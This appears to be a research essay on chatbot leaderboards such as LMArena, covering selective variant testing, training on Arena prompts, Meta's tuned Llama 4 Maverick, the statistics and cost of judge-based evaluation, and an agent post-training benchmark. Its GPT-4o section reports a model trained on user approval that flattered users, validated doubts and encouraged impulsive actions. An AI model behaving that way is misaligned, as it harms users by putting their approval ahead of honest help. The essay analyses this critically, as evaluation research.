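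Arena still allows selective submission and presents it as a benefit. Its FAQ says that companies have always tested many variations privately, and that codenamed models let the public influence which ones move forward. If a company releases one of these models, only that model's score joins the leaderboard. The FAQ also says that Arena funds itself by selling evaluations to businesses and AI laboratories, so some of its customers may be companies whose models it ranks.

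How often developers use the option is unknown. Arena's changelog records the models that join each leaderboard, but not how many variants their developers tried first. The mid-2025 policy allowed votes on models that never became public to be released, but only under the label "anonymous", which would make it hard to count variants by developer. Someone could repeat the 2025 audit by asking codenamed models who made them, but this works only if the models answer. In that audit, one of Amazon's variants, "raspberry", did not reveal its identity in most replies and named Amazon in only three.

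## Tuning models to an arena's prompts and voters

Besides testing variants to choose among models it already has, a developer can train its next model on the prompts Arena visitors type and the answers they prefer. The evidence on how well this works comes from one controlled experiment and from events at Meta and OpenAI in April 2025.

### Training on Arena conversations

Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter base model three times, each for 1,300 steps of 128 examples, varying only the mixture of examples. Arena battles made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the mixture, and the rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size. The team also evaluated the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general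 knowledge.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose 112% in relative terms. If human voters agreed with the judge, the model trained on the most Arena data would be about 204 rating points ahead of the one trained on none. The team did not tune the mixture or the training settings, so a developer who did might gain more.

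The flat MMLU scores, which Singh and colleagues took as a sign that the gains were specific to the Arena, are weak evidence for that conclusion. MMLU mostly measures knowledge that a model picks up in pretraining, so a short round of fine-tuning on chat is unlikely to raise the scores. They also fall and then partly recover as the share of Arena data grows, but with one training run per mixture, this could be chance. Testing other open-ended tasks, such as editing or giving advice, would have been more informative.

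Arena objected that the experiment used a static set of prompts, a model judge and no human votes, so the 112% gain did not represent results on the Arena. Singh and colleagues had chosen Arena-Hard because its ranking has a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. But a benchmark that ranks different companies' models well can still be wrong about three versions of one model. A model trained on Arena battles may also pick up the length and formatting of leading chatbots' answers, which the judge, GPT-4o, could reward more than people do. Arena is right that the size of the gain doesn't carry over to real voters. Some gain among them still seems likely, because the prompts came from Arena users and the measured gain was so large.

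### Why old prompts help on a live test

LMArena argues that models can't memorise the test because visitors write new prompts every day. Singh and colleagues checked this with 197,217 single-message conversations that the Arena had sent to Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% when the team included prompts with nearly the same meaning.

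In Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination*, which covers 355,575 battles from May to December 2024, about 75% of each day's prompts had no close match on any earlier day. Arena used a looser definition of a match, so the other 25% includes many reworded prompts. Greetings such as "hi" made up 2.1% of the data. People also reused favourite puzzles, such as counting the r's in "strawberry", especially when a new model came out. A developer can predict some of the prompts a new model will get in its first week.

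Knowing the answers to repeated prompts would not help a model much by itself. Suppose 7.3% of next month's prompts are repeats, and a model that otherwise wins half its battles wins all of these. Its win rate rises to 53.7%, a lead of about 25 rating points. The real benefit would be smaller, because no model can reliably win a battle over a prompt like "hi" and the Arena filters out many of the most repeated prompts. In LMSYS's *What’s up with Llama 3?* (2024), about 9% of the prompts in Llama 3's battles with other top models were duplicates, and removing them did not significantly change its win rate.

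Most of the benefit probably comes from knowing what people ask and what kind of answer they expect. A developer can use this knowledge without training on any Arena conversations, for example by giving more weight to existing data that resembles the Arena's prompts or by generating new examples in the same style. This knowledge matters more because the Arena's prompts are not typical of chatbot use overall. Its users are disproportionately programmers, and at the time of the audit it limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded questions about long documents.

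### Who gets the data

A developer that serves its own model sees every prompt the Arena sends to that model. If another company hosts the model, the developer may have to rely on public data or ask the Arena for a 20% sample of the model's battles.

A developer also receives more data if it has more models on the site and they appear more often. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three, so Meta's 27 private variants would have brought in many prompts as well as scores. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they had received 62.8%, 68 times the combined share of Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley, the Allen Institute for AI and similar non-profit laboratories.

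To learn which answers people prefer, a developer needs votes as well as prompts. Under its mid-2025 policy, LMArena offered developers of unreleased models a sample of up to 20% of the votes and, on request, early access to battles that included their own models' answers. It also promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025. Anyone can use those votes to recompute the ranking, but they are no use for training a chatbot without the conversations. Also in July 2025, LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations that can be used for training.

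Under its current policy, Arena still promises conversation data to developers who test unreleased models, "to help them improve their models", but does not state how much. Private testing therefore gives a developer training data that its rivals may not have.

### Overfitting, or learning what people want

Whether training on this data is a problem depends on what the model learns from it. *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2025) distinguishes training on the test set, which is clearly wrong, from training on the test task, which can be a legitimate way to improve a model. Training on people's preferences makes sense if the goal is a chatbot that people prefer, but it is unfair when some developers can do this far more than others.

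Singh and colleagues proposed limiting private variants partly to even out access to data. Dominguez-Olmedo replies that developers who already have the data would keep their advantage, and that rich companies can buy human preferences elsewhere. Dominguez-Olmedo also proposes that the Arena release all its data, since extra data would then add little. The fine-tuning experiment fits this argument, because the first 30% of Arena data raised the win rate by 19.2 points and the next 40% by only 7.2. Privacy is one obstacle to a full release, because LMArena's policy allowed it to publish prompts only from users who had agreed.

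Equal access would make the ranking fairer, but it would not show whether a higher score means a better chatbot. Researchers could test that by repeating the fine-tuning experiment and having people blindly compare the model trained on no Arena data with the one trained on 70% Arena data.

| Comparison | What a gain would rule out as the only explanation |
|---|---|
| New Arena prompts with no close match in the training data | Memorised answers |
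| Prompts from users of an ordinary chat application | Practice at the Arena's favourite tasks |
| The same prompts, with experts checking the answers | A manner that appeals to hurried voters |

A model could pass the first two tests and fail the third, which would mean it had learned something general about what people choose without becoming more useful to them. Singh and colleagues ran none of these comparisons, so their experiment shows that Arena data helps on a test like the Arena but doesn't explain why.

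### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 and advertised an Arena score of 1417, just below Google's first-placed Gemini 2.5 Pro. The launch announcement, which Willison quotes, attributed the score to "an experimental chat version". According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), Meta's documentation added that it had optimised this version "for conversationality". The downloadable model was a different version.

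The Arena published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the model's answers as long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Style control lowered the model from second place to fifth. The released version came 32nd when the Arena tested it. *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* notes that the released version ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time.

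Ranks exaggerate the difference because many models had nearly equal scores. But if the experimental version had succeeded mainly because of length and formatting, style control should have moved it much closer to 32nd. The rest of its advantage must have come from something style control did not correct for, such as a friendlier tone, or from answers that really were better for these voters. A reader who looked only at the corrected ranking would still have expected to download one of the five best models.

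Meta told The Verge that it experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was optimised for chat and "also performs well on LMArena". Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test sets. He said the uneven quality users reported came from services that had not yet set the model up properly. Setup problems could explain poor results outside the Arena in the first few days, but not why Meta had submitted a different model to the Arena.

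Mark Zuckerberg described the tuning more directly in an interview with Patel later that month (*Mark Zuckerberg*), by which time the released version ranked 35th. He said it had been "relatively easy" for Meta's team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released version had no such tuning. He also said that optimising too much for benchmarks like the Arena had "led us astray", because it had not produced the highest quality, the most use or the best feedback in Meta's own assistant.

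If Zuckerberg is right, Meta's gains failed the second test in the table, because they did not carry over to people using an ordinary product. But he gave no figures, and he was explaining a disappointing rank.

In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, and that Zuckerberg had "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". His account may not be first-hand, because he had also said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. It is consistent with what Meta had already disclosed about the Arena in its documentation. It also doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial, because submitting a specially tuned model is different from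 training on a test's questions.

The Verge found that Meta had not explicitly broken the Arena's rules. The organisers said Meta should have been clearer about the customisation, and promised to update their policies. A developer who wants an early score must now confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, publicly commit to releasing the model within two weeks, and keep it available to Arena for at least 30 days.

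These rules make it more likely that people can use the model that earned the score. They do not restrict tuning, so Meta could have kept second place by releasing the experimental version to everyone. The policy that Arena published on 30 April 2026 let developers choose the system prompt used to test a public model. A system prompt is the set of instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, and a developer could use one to change a model's tone or formatting without any training. The current policy omits the sentence that allowed this.

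### GPT-4o and users' approval

OpenAI collected its own votes through ChatGPT, which sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and was doing so millions of times a day. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes how the company trained GPT-4o on these choices, a method its staff called "local user preference optimization". The fuller text that Low (2025) reprinted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* adds that early versions trained heavily in this way hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. But one that OpenAI entered anonymously in the Arena did far better there than the company had expected. GPT-4o went to the top of the leaderboard in May 2024.

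This account relies on unnamed employees, but it bears on whether training on votes teaches a model only what one site's users prefer. The training votes came from ChatGPT users and the gain appeared among Arena voters, so the model must have learned preferences that the two groups share. The flat results on science and reasoning suggest that those preferences had little to do with ability on hard problems, though people may also have liked clearer explanations or a more pleasant tone.

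The April 2025 update went further in using approval by adding a reward for thumbs-up clicks. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

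Changes that seem harmless separately can have this effect together. Suppose, for example, that a user describes a bad business plan, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one.

| Answer | Primary signal | User approval | Total with approval at 20% | Total with approval at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Training still favours the frank answer when approval counts for 20% of the total, but the preference reverses above about 29%. A change that raises the weight from 10% to 20% would look safe when tested separately, and another of the same size might too, but together they could reverse the preference.

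OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem for two reasons. Its offline tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Its A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version, tracked clicks, choices between two answers and usage. These measures were close to the signals OpenAI had trained on, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on them.

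Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes how the company chose the update. Engineers made many candidates and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. A version called HH won the A/B test. Users preferred its answers, and more of them came back each day. OpenAI selected from many variants as well as training them, so HH could have won partly because it happened to be the most agreeable.

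OpenAI wrote that some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly" off, but that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. In both accounts, the company had a warning from people who had spent time with the model, but released it because the user data looked good.

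The rollout finished on 25 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on the 27th to reduce the flattery and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. It first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A click records how someone feels about one answer, so it can't show whether they regret acting on the advice a month later.

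OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Families of ChatGPT users who killed themselves or became delusional have since sued the company, accusing it of putting engagement ahead of safety with GPT-4o. How far the chatbot caused these crises is disputed.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over poor behaviour even when A/B tests look good. The second promise matters more for faults nobody has thought to test for. Zuckerberg's proposed alternative to arenas was to track how people use and rate the product, which would not have caught HH's sycophancy because HH did well on those measures.

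Users can also object when a model becomes less agreeable. OpenAI described GPT-5, released in August 2025, as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. Many users complained that it was cold, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI's models in the Arena, chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the main priority was "better use of user signals" and gave as an example of the goal that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". By then, according to Low's reprint, OpenAI had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from counting for too much, and a spokeswoman said the company balances such feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

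## What it costs to detect a real improvement

Expert review and extensive testing are expensive, and the cost depends mainly on how small an improvement the developer wants to detect. Confirming a small lead takes many comparisons because the better model wins only slightly more often than it loses.

### Votes for a head-to-head comparison

A model with a 10-point lead in Arena score wins 51.4% of its battles against the other model. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a formula for the number of questions an evaluation needs. For votes between two models, it becomes

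$$n=\frac{(z_1+z_2)^2\,p(1-p)}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

where $p$ is the true share of votes for the better model. Setting $z_1$ to 1.96 gives the usual 95% confidence interval, and $z_2$ depends on how often the developer wants to detect a lead that is really there.

With $z_2=0$, a 10-point lead requires about 4,600 votes. If the better model wins exactly 51.4% of them, the interval just excludes a tie. But its share will fall below 51.4% by chance about half the time, and the developer will then miss the lead. Detecting the lead 80% of the time requires $z_2=0.84$, which raises the number of votes to about 9,500.

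| True lead in rating points | Share of votes won | Votes for the interval to just exclude a tie | Votes for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | 18,500 | 37,900 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 | 9,500 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 180 | 380 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 45 | 90 |

Halving the lead quadruples the number of votes needed. These figures assume that every vote compares the two models directly. If each model plays a range of equally strong opponents, as in the Arena, each score has its own error. The interval for a 10-point lead then excludes a tie only after about 9,300 votes for each model, which is four times the total needed with direct comparisons.

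Some of the Arena's boards are much less precise than this. In October 2026, the leader on the mathematics board could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*).

### When two votes decide first place

Even a large number of votes may not settle which model ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard's top model. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the Bradley-Terry model to confirm the change.

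| Leaderboard | Who judged | Votes removed | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Model judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Web development | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | Model judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

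The two Chatbot Arena votes were losses by one version of GPT-4 to models ranked 43rd and 45th. A surprise loss like this lowers a score almost twice as much as a loss to an equal, but for a model with 5,000 votes the drop is only about a sixth of a rating point, so the top two models were practically tied. Removing two random votes would almost never change the order. The result suggests that first place is not meaningful when the lead is a fraction of a point.

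Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's ranking is sturdier because it uses experts and carefully written questions. Experts can't fully explain this, since the ranking from a model judge was also fairly sturdy. MT-Bench also compares only six models, so the gap between first and second may be wider.

### Comparing checkpoints on the same prompts

A model judge makes large numbers of comparisons affordable, but the same statistics apply. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of

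$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{805}}=3.5\text{ percentage points}$$

or about 24 rating points. If a developer tests two checkpoints on different sets of 805 prompts, the margin for the gap between them is 4.9 percentage points.

Using the same prompts for both checkpoints reduces this margin, because some prompts are hard for both and some are easy for both. Miller gives the standard error of the gap as

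$$SE_{A-B}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two checkpoints' scores across prompts. With a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls from 4.9 to 3.5 points, and with 0.8 it falls to 2.2. A developer can also have the judge compare the two checkpoints' answers directly, without a baseline. For closely matched checkpoints, this gives the same 3.5-point margin as a correlation of 0.5, so the baseline is worth keeping only if the correlation is higher.

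Having each checkpoint answer every prompt several times also reduces noise. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that when two models answer the same questions, the variation in a model's answers to each question usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On a benchmark of 164 programming problems, two models had to differ by 11 percentage points to pass a significance test. Pairing, which compares the models question by question, reduced this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers reduced it to between 2 and 4.

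Repeated answers help only up to a point, though. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. By the same formula, unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6, because the test still has 198 questions. Miller also advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, to make its answers more consistent. Doing so changes the model being tested and can make scores vary more from question to question.

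Related questions also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Arena-Hard's 1,000 verdicts per model come from 500 prompts, so treating the verdicts as independent would make the margin of error too narrow. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

### More judge calls don't remove bias

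A judge's own randomness is easy to reduce. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini changed 8% of its verdicts when asked again at an ordinary temperature setting. Averaging several calls removes most of this variation, and adding prompts reduces the rest of the random error.

Neither helps if the judge favours one checkpoint's habits. If that bias gives the checkpoint a 52% win rate when people see no difference, the developer has about a 20% chance of finding a statistically significant but false improvement with 805 prompts, and a 98% chance with 10,000.

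A judge that usually agrees with people can still rank models incorrectly. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a judge that is right on a share $r$ of cases can overstate or understate a model's score by as much as $1-r$. In the worst case, it could reverse the order of two models whose true scores differ by almost $2(1-r)$, which is 30 percentage points for a judge that is right 85% of the time. Real judges' errors are rarely that large, but the agreement rate alone isn't enough to determine their size.

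Correcting for a known bias such as length can also backfire. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* found that in a set of summaries people had scored for quality, longer summaries were better, with a correlation of 0.79, and correcting for length made it harder to identify the best ones. The developer needs some human judgments to know whether a correction will help.

### Variation between training runs

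The comparisons so far have been between two checkpoints, which is enough for a developer who only wants to choose one to release. But a researcher usually wants to know whether a training method is better, and the same method can produce a better or worse model depending on random choices such as the order of the training examples.

Suppose that repeated runs of each method have win rates with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and that the new method is better by 1.4 points, or 10 rating points. If the researcher trains one model with each method, the worse method will come out ahead about 15% of the time, even with perfect measurement. The number of runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gain is

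$$R=\frac{2\times1^2\times(1.96+0.84)^2}{1.4^2}\approx 8$$

for each method, or 16 in total. The standard deviation of 1 point is only an assumption, and the real figure may be much larger, as the wide spread between Lamparth and colleagues' length-penalty runs suggests.

Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints from one run can remove some short-term variation. In an example from Wang, averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the gap between two training runs on a set of software tasks from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. But this averaging can't show how the results would have differed with another random start.

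Reported margins of error often omit some of these sources. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. The true standard errors would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as the reported ones.

### What votes and judge calls cost

*JudgeLM* (2023) reports paying about $4,000 for 100,000 GPT-4 judgments, or 4 cents each. GPT-6 Astra now costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with a 50% discount for jobs that can wait, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol.

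Suppose a judge reads 1,500 tokens, including the instructions and both answers, and writes 300. One call costs 3 cents with Astra and 0.6 cents with Sol. Judging 805 prompts in both orders takes 1,610 calls, which cost about $48 with Astra and $10 with Sol. A judge that reasons at length costs much more. If Astra wrote 2,000 tokens per verdict, the same test would cost about $185.

Developers can pay less for text that stays the same across calls, such as the judging instructions. Anthropic charges 2.5% of the standard input price when Claude Fable 5.1 reuses text it has already processed.

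Human votes have no standard price, because the cost depends on who votes and how carefully. A rater who earns $30 an hour and spends three minutes on each comparison costs $1.50 per vote, so 9,500 votes would cost $14,250. Experts cost more. At $100 an hour, the 225 hours that experts spent comparing research plans for Goel and colleagues would cost $22,500.

Arena visitors vote for free, but collecting their votes takes time. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, collected 12,190 votes on a group of test models in six days. At that rate, collecting 9,500 votes on a single pair of models would take nearly five days.

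### Combining many verdicts with a few votes

Prediction-powered estimation uses a small number of human votes to measure a judge's bias and correct for it. The judge scores a large set of $N$ prompts, and both the judge and people score another $n$ prompts. The estimated win rate is

$$\hat\theta=\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i}_{\text{judge's average}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-\tilde s_j)}_{\text{average human-minus-judge gap}}$$

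where $\tilde s$ is the judge's verdict and $s$ is the human vote, each 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

Suppose a checkpoint wins 56% of 10,000 comparisons according to the judge. On another 500 prompts, it wins 57% according to the judge and 53% according to people. Subtracting this 4-point gap from 56% gives a corrected win rate of 52%. This estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, as long as the 500 prompts are a fair sample.

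The correction has its own random error because it relies on only 500 votes. If the judge and the voters disagree on 30% of prompts, the 95% margin is 4.9 percentage points. The 500 votes alone would give a margin of 4.4 points, so adding the judge makes the estimate less precise. When wins and losses are about equal, the judge has to agree with voters more than 75% of the time for this simple version to help.

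The solution is to give the judge less weight:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-\lambda\tilde s_j)$$

With $\lambda=0$ the formula uses only the votes, and with $\lambda=1$ it is the simple version. The best $\lambda$ in the example is 0.38, which gives a win rate of 52.6% with a margin of 4.0 points. About 590 human votes without a judge would give the same precision, so the 10,000 judged prompts save the developer about 90 votes.

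### How many votes a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that even unlimited judge verdicts can't make each human vote count for more than $1/(1-\rho^2)$ votes, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. No other unbiased method does better with the same yes-or-no data. A judge can therefore reduce the number of human votes needed by at most a fraction $\rho^2$.

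If wins and losses are equally common and the judge errs equally often in both directions, a judge with agreement rate $a$ has a correlation of $2a-1$. The table applies this to the 9,500 votes needed for a 10-point lead.

| Agreement with individual votes | Largest possible saving | Votes still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 13% | 8,200 |
| 75% | 25% | 7,100 |
| 85% | 49% | 4,800 |
| 95% | 81% | 1,800 |

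The first row is close to current practice. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.3% of about 55,000 Arena votes. A panel of much older judges in Frick and colleagues' data agreed with 68.6% of a different set of votes. Although the two sets aren't directly comparable, the similar rates suggest that much of the disagreement comes from the voters and would remain with a better judge.

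Dorner and colleagues' main result is that a judge no better at judging than the tested model is at its task can at most halve the number of human labels needed. Suppose that a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge makes 100 mistakes in marking them. A judge that approves every answer makes 100 mistakes and provides no information. The most useful judge with 100 mistakes flags all 100 wrong answers along with 100 right ones. This judge has a $\rho^2$ of 0.44 and can save up to 44% of the labels. The maximum saving approaches half as the tested model's mistakes become rarer.

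The theorem applies only when the judge's agreement rate is no higher than the tested model's score. This condition often holds for a new model that answers most questions correctly, but not for two close checkpoints, because each wins about 50% of the time and nearly any judge agrees with people more often than that. Savings of more than half are then possible in principle, but the judge would have to match more than 85% of individual votes. On MT-Bench, experts matched each other on only 81%.

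In tests by Dorner and colleagues, the saving on MT-Bench came close to half for some models but never reached it. On multiple-choice questions, it clearly exceeded half only when strong judges graded a much weaker model. Letting the judge give probabilities improved the results slightly. Larger savings are also possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

A developer can estimate from a small pilot how much human annotation an automatic metric will save. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that when people and the metric both score two systems on the same inputs, the fraction saved is approximately the squared correlation between the human score differences and the metric score differences. Because the correlation is squared, even a metric that reliably scores the worse answer higher is useful, since the developer can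 see from the human labels that its scores need reversing.

Sargent and colleagues adapt the method to arenas that choose which models to compare as votes come in. Their version gives the judge a separate weight for each pair of models. In tests on synthetic data, it reduced evaluation costs by up to 53%. They also prove that a site must keep collecting human votes on a pair to estimate its win rate with the usual precision.

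For a research loop, the main drawback is that the human votes collected for one checkpoint can't be reused for another, because a judge's bias can differ between models. Collecting 500 votes for each of 700 candidates would take 350,000 votes, which would cost $525,000 at $1.50 each.

### Which judge tests predict the result of training

Developers could save money by testing a judge or reward model once, before training with it. Frick and colleagues built Preference Proxy Evaluations to find out which tests predict how good the trained chatbot will be.

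Researchers used each of nine reward models to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B. The original model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers labelled the answer the reward model scored highest as preferred and one of the others as rejected. They then trained the copy on these pairs with direct preference optimisation. Arena visitors compared the nine resulting chatbots with each other and with three unmodified Llama models.

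The best of the nine reward models raised the chatbot's Arena score from 1178 to 1216. Four others produced chatbots that scored slightly below the starting model, but the scores have margins of error of about 10 points either way, so these four may have made no difference.

The best predictor of a chatbot's score was how often its reward model agreed with people on individual pairs of answers, measured on 16,038 stored Arena votes. The correlation was 0.77, and it rose to 0.80 when the team gave more weight to the kinds of prompt on which a reward model did worst, perhaps because training exploits weak spots. How well a reward model ranked 20 existing chatbots had almost no correlation with the score, which makes sense because training depends on choosing between similar answers from one model.

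Scores on RewardBench, the standard test at the time, correlated negatively with the result. But the team had chosen the reward models for their high RewardBench scores, and a test often loses its predictive power among candidates that all scored highly on it.

With only nine reward models, the correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The correlation is also probably too high, because the team compared many measures and reported the best. The team trained only one chatbot with each reward model, so some of the differences between chatbots could come from variation between training runs. The stored votes and the final votes came from the same site, so a reward model that rewarded the styles Arena users like would do well on both. The correlations fell slightly when the team corrected the final scores for style.

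*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that agreement on pairs is too coarse a test because it treats all errors as equally harmful. For example, a reward model might badly misjudge a kind of answer that the chatbot never writes, and that error might do little harm. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) instead tests reward models on six aspects of preference, and reports that the results correlate strongly with the performance of chatbots trained on those reward models.

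### What a research loop can afford

The table shows how many candidates a loop could test for $10,000, excluding training costs. GPT-6 Sol judges each prompt in both orders, and each human vote costs $1.50. The detectable gain is one the test would find 80% of the time.

| Test for each candidate | Cost | Detectable gain | Candidates for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, 805 prompts | $10 | 34 rating points | 1,035 |
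| Judge, 9,500 prompts | $114 | 10 rating points | 87 |
| Judge, 10,500 prompts, with 500 human votes | $876 | 40 rating points | 11 |
| 9,500 human votes | $14,250 | 10 rating points | 0 |

The first two tests detect what the judge prefers, which may be longer or more flattering answers, and the last two detect what the voters prefer. None of them shows whether a training method would work as well a second time, because that would require repeating the training run.

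A loop can use the cheap test to choose candidates for the expensive one. Screening 700 candidates with the cheap test would cost about $6,800. Even if none were better than the current model, about 17 would pass by luck, and others might pass because of the judge's bias. The remaining money would pay for human votes on three candidates.

Those votes would reliably confirm only gains of about 40 rating points or more, and most single changes to a training method probably produce smaller gains. The loop could instead use the judge to accept several small changes, then have people test them together. Four changes that each add 10 points would be detectable with 500 votes if their effects added up, whereas testing each one separately would take thousands of votes. But if the combined version failed, the developer wouldn't know which changes to undo.

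## AI agents that post-train models against a score

PostTrainBench, which Rank and colleagues released in March 2026, has an AI agent run this kind of research loop. The agent receives a small base model, one target benchmark and a computer with one H100 graphics processor. It has ten hours to raise the model's score and must submit a trained checkpoint at the end. It gets no starter code, training data or settings, but it can search the internet and run the benchmark on its checkpoints.

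Four base models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) and seven benchmarks make 28 pairs. Programs score five benchmarks exactly: school arithmetic, competition mathematics (AIME 2025), short programming tasks (HumanEval), multiple-choice science questions (GPQA) and function calling, in which the model writes a command for a software tool. GPT-5-mini judges the other two, creative writing (from Arena-Hard) and HealthBench.

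In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. The base model solved none of the first 20 problems. The agent downloaded a set of programming examples, removed any that contained function names from the test, and began training on the remaining 203,178. The job timed out after nearly six hours, 38% complete. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the trained model scored 28.7%. After the agent trained again on 30,000 examples, the score rose to 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees.

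Processor time costs $2.50 to $3 an hour, so a run costs up to about $30 and the full set of 28 runs up to $840. The agents' model fees ranged from less than $35 to about $910, apparently for a full set. Training a candidate therefore costs far less than the $14,250 it would cost to confirm a 10-point lead with human votes.

### Where the 23.2% comes from

The best agent in the first results, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for their makers' official versions. These are weighted averages, and the weight of benchmark $i$ is

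$$w_i\propto\frac{1}{s_i^{\text{official}}-s_i^{\text{base}}}$$

where $s_i^{\text{official}}$ and $s_i^{\text{base}}$ are the average scores of the official and base models. Under these weights, closing the whole gap on any one benchmark adds the same 6.2 points. An agent's overall score therefore depends only on the average share of the gap it closes, which for Opus 4.6 was 36%.

The last column of the table shows that share for each benchmark, calculated from the average scores that Rank and colleagues report.

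| Benchmark | Scoring | Base model | Base model with worked examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official version | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | Exact | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% | 89% |
| Science (GPQA) | Exact | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% | 61% |
| School arithmetic | Exact | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% | 31% |
| HealthBench | Judge | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% | 28% |
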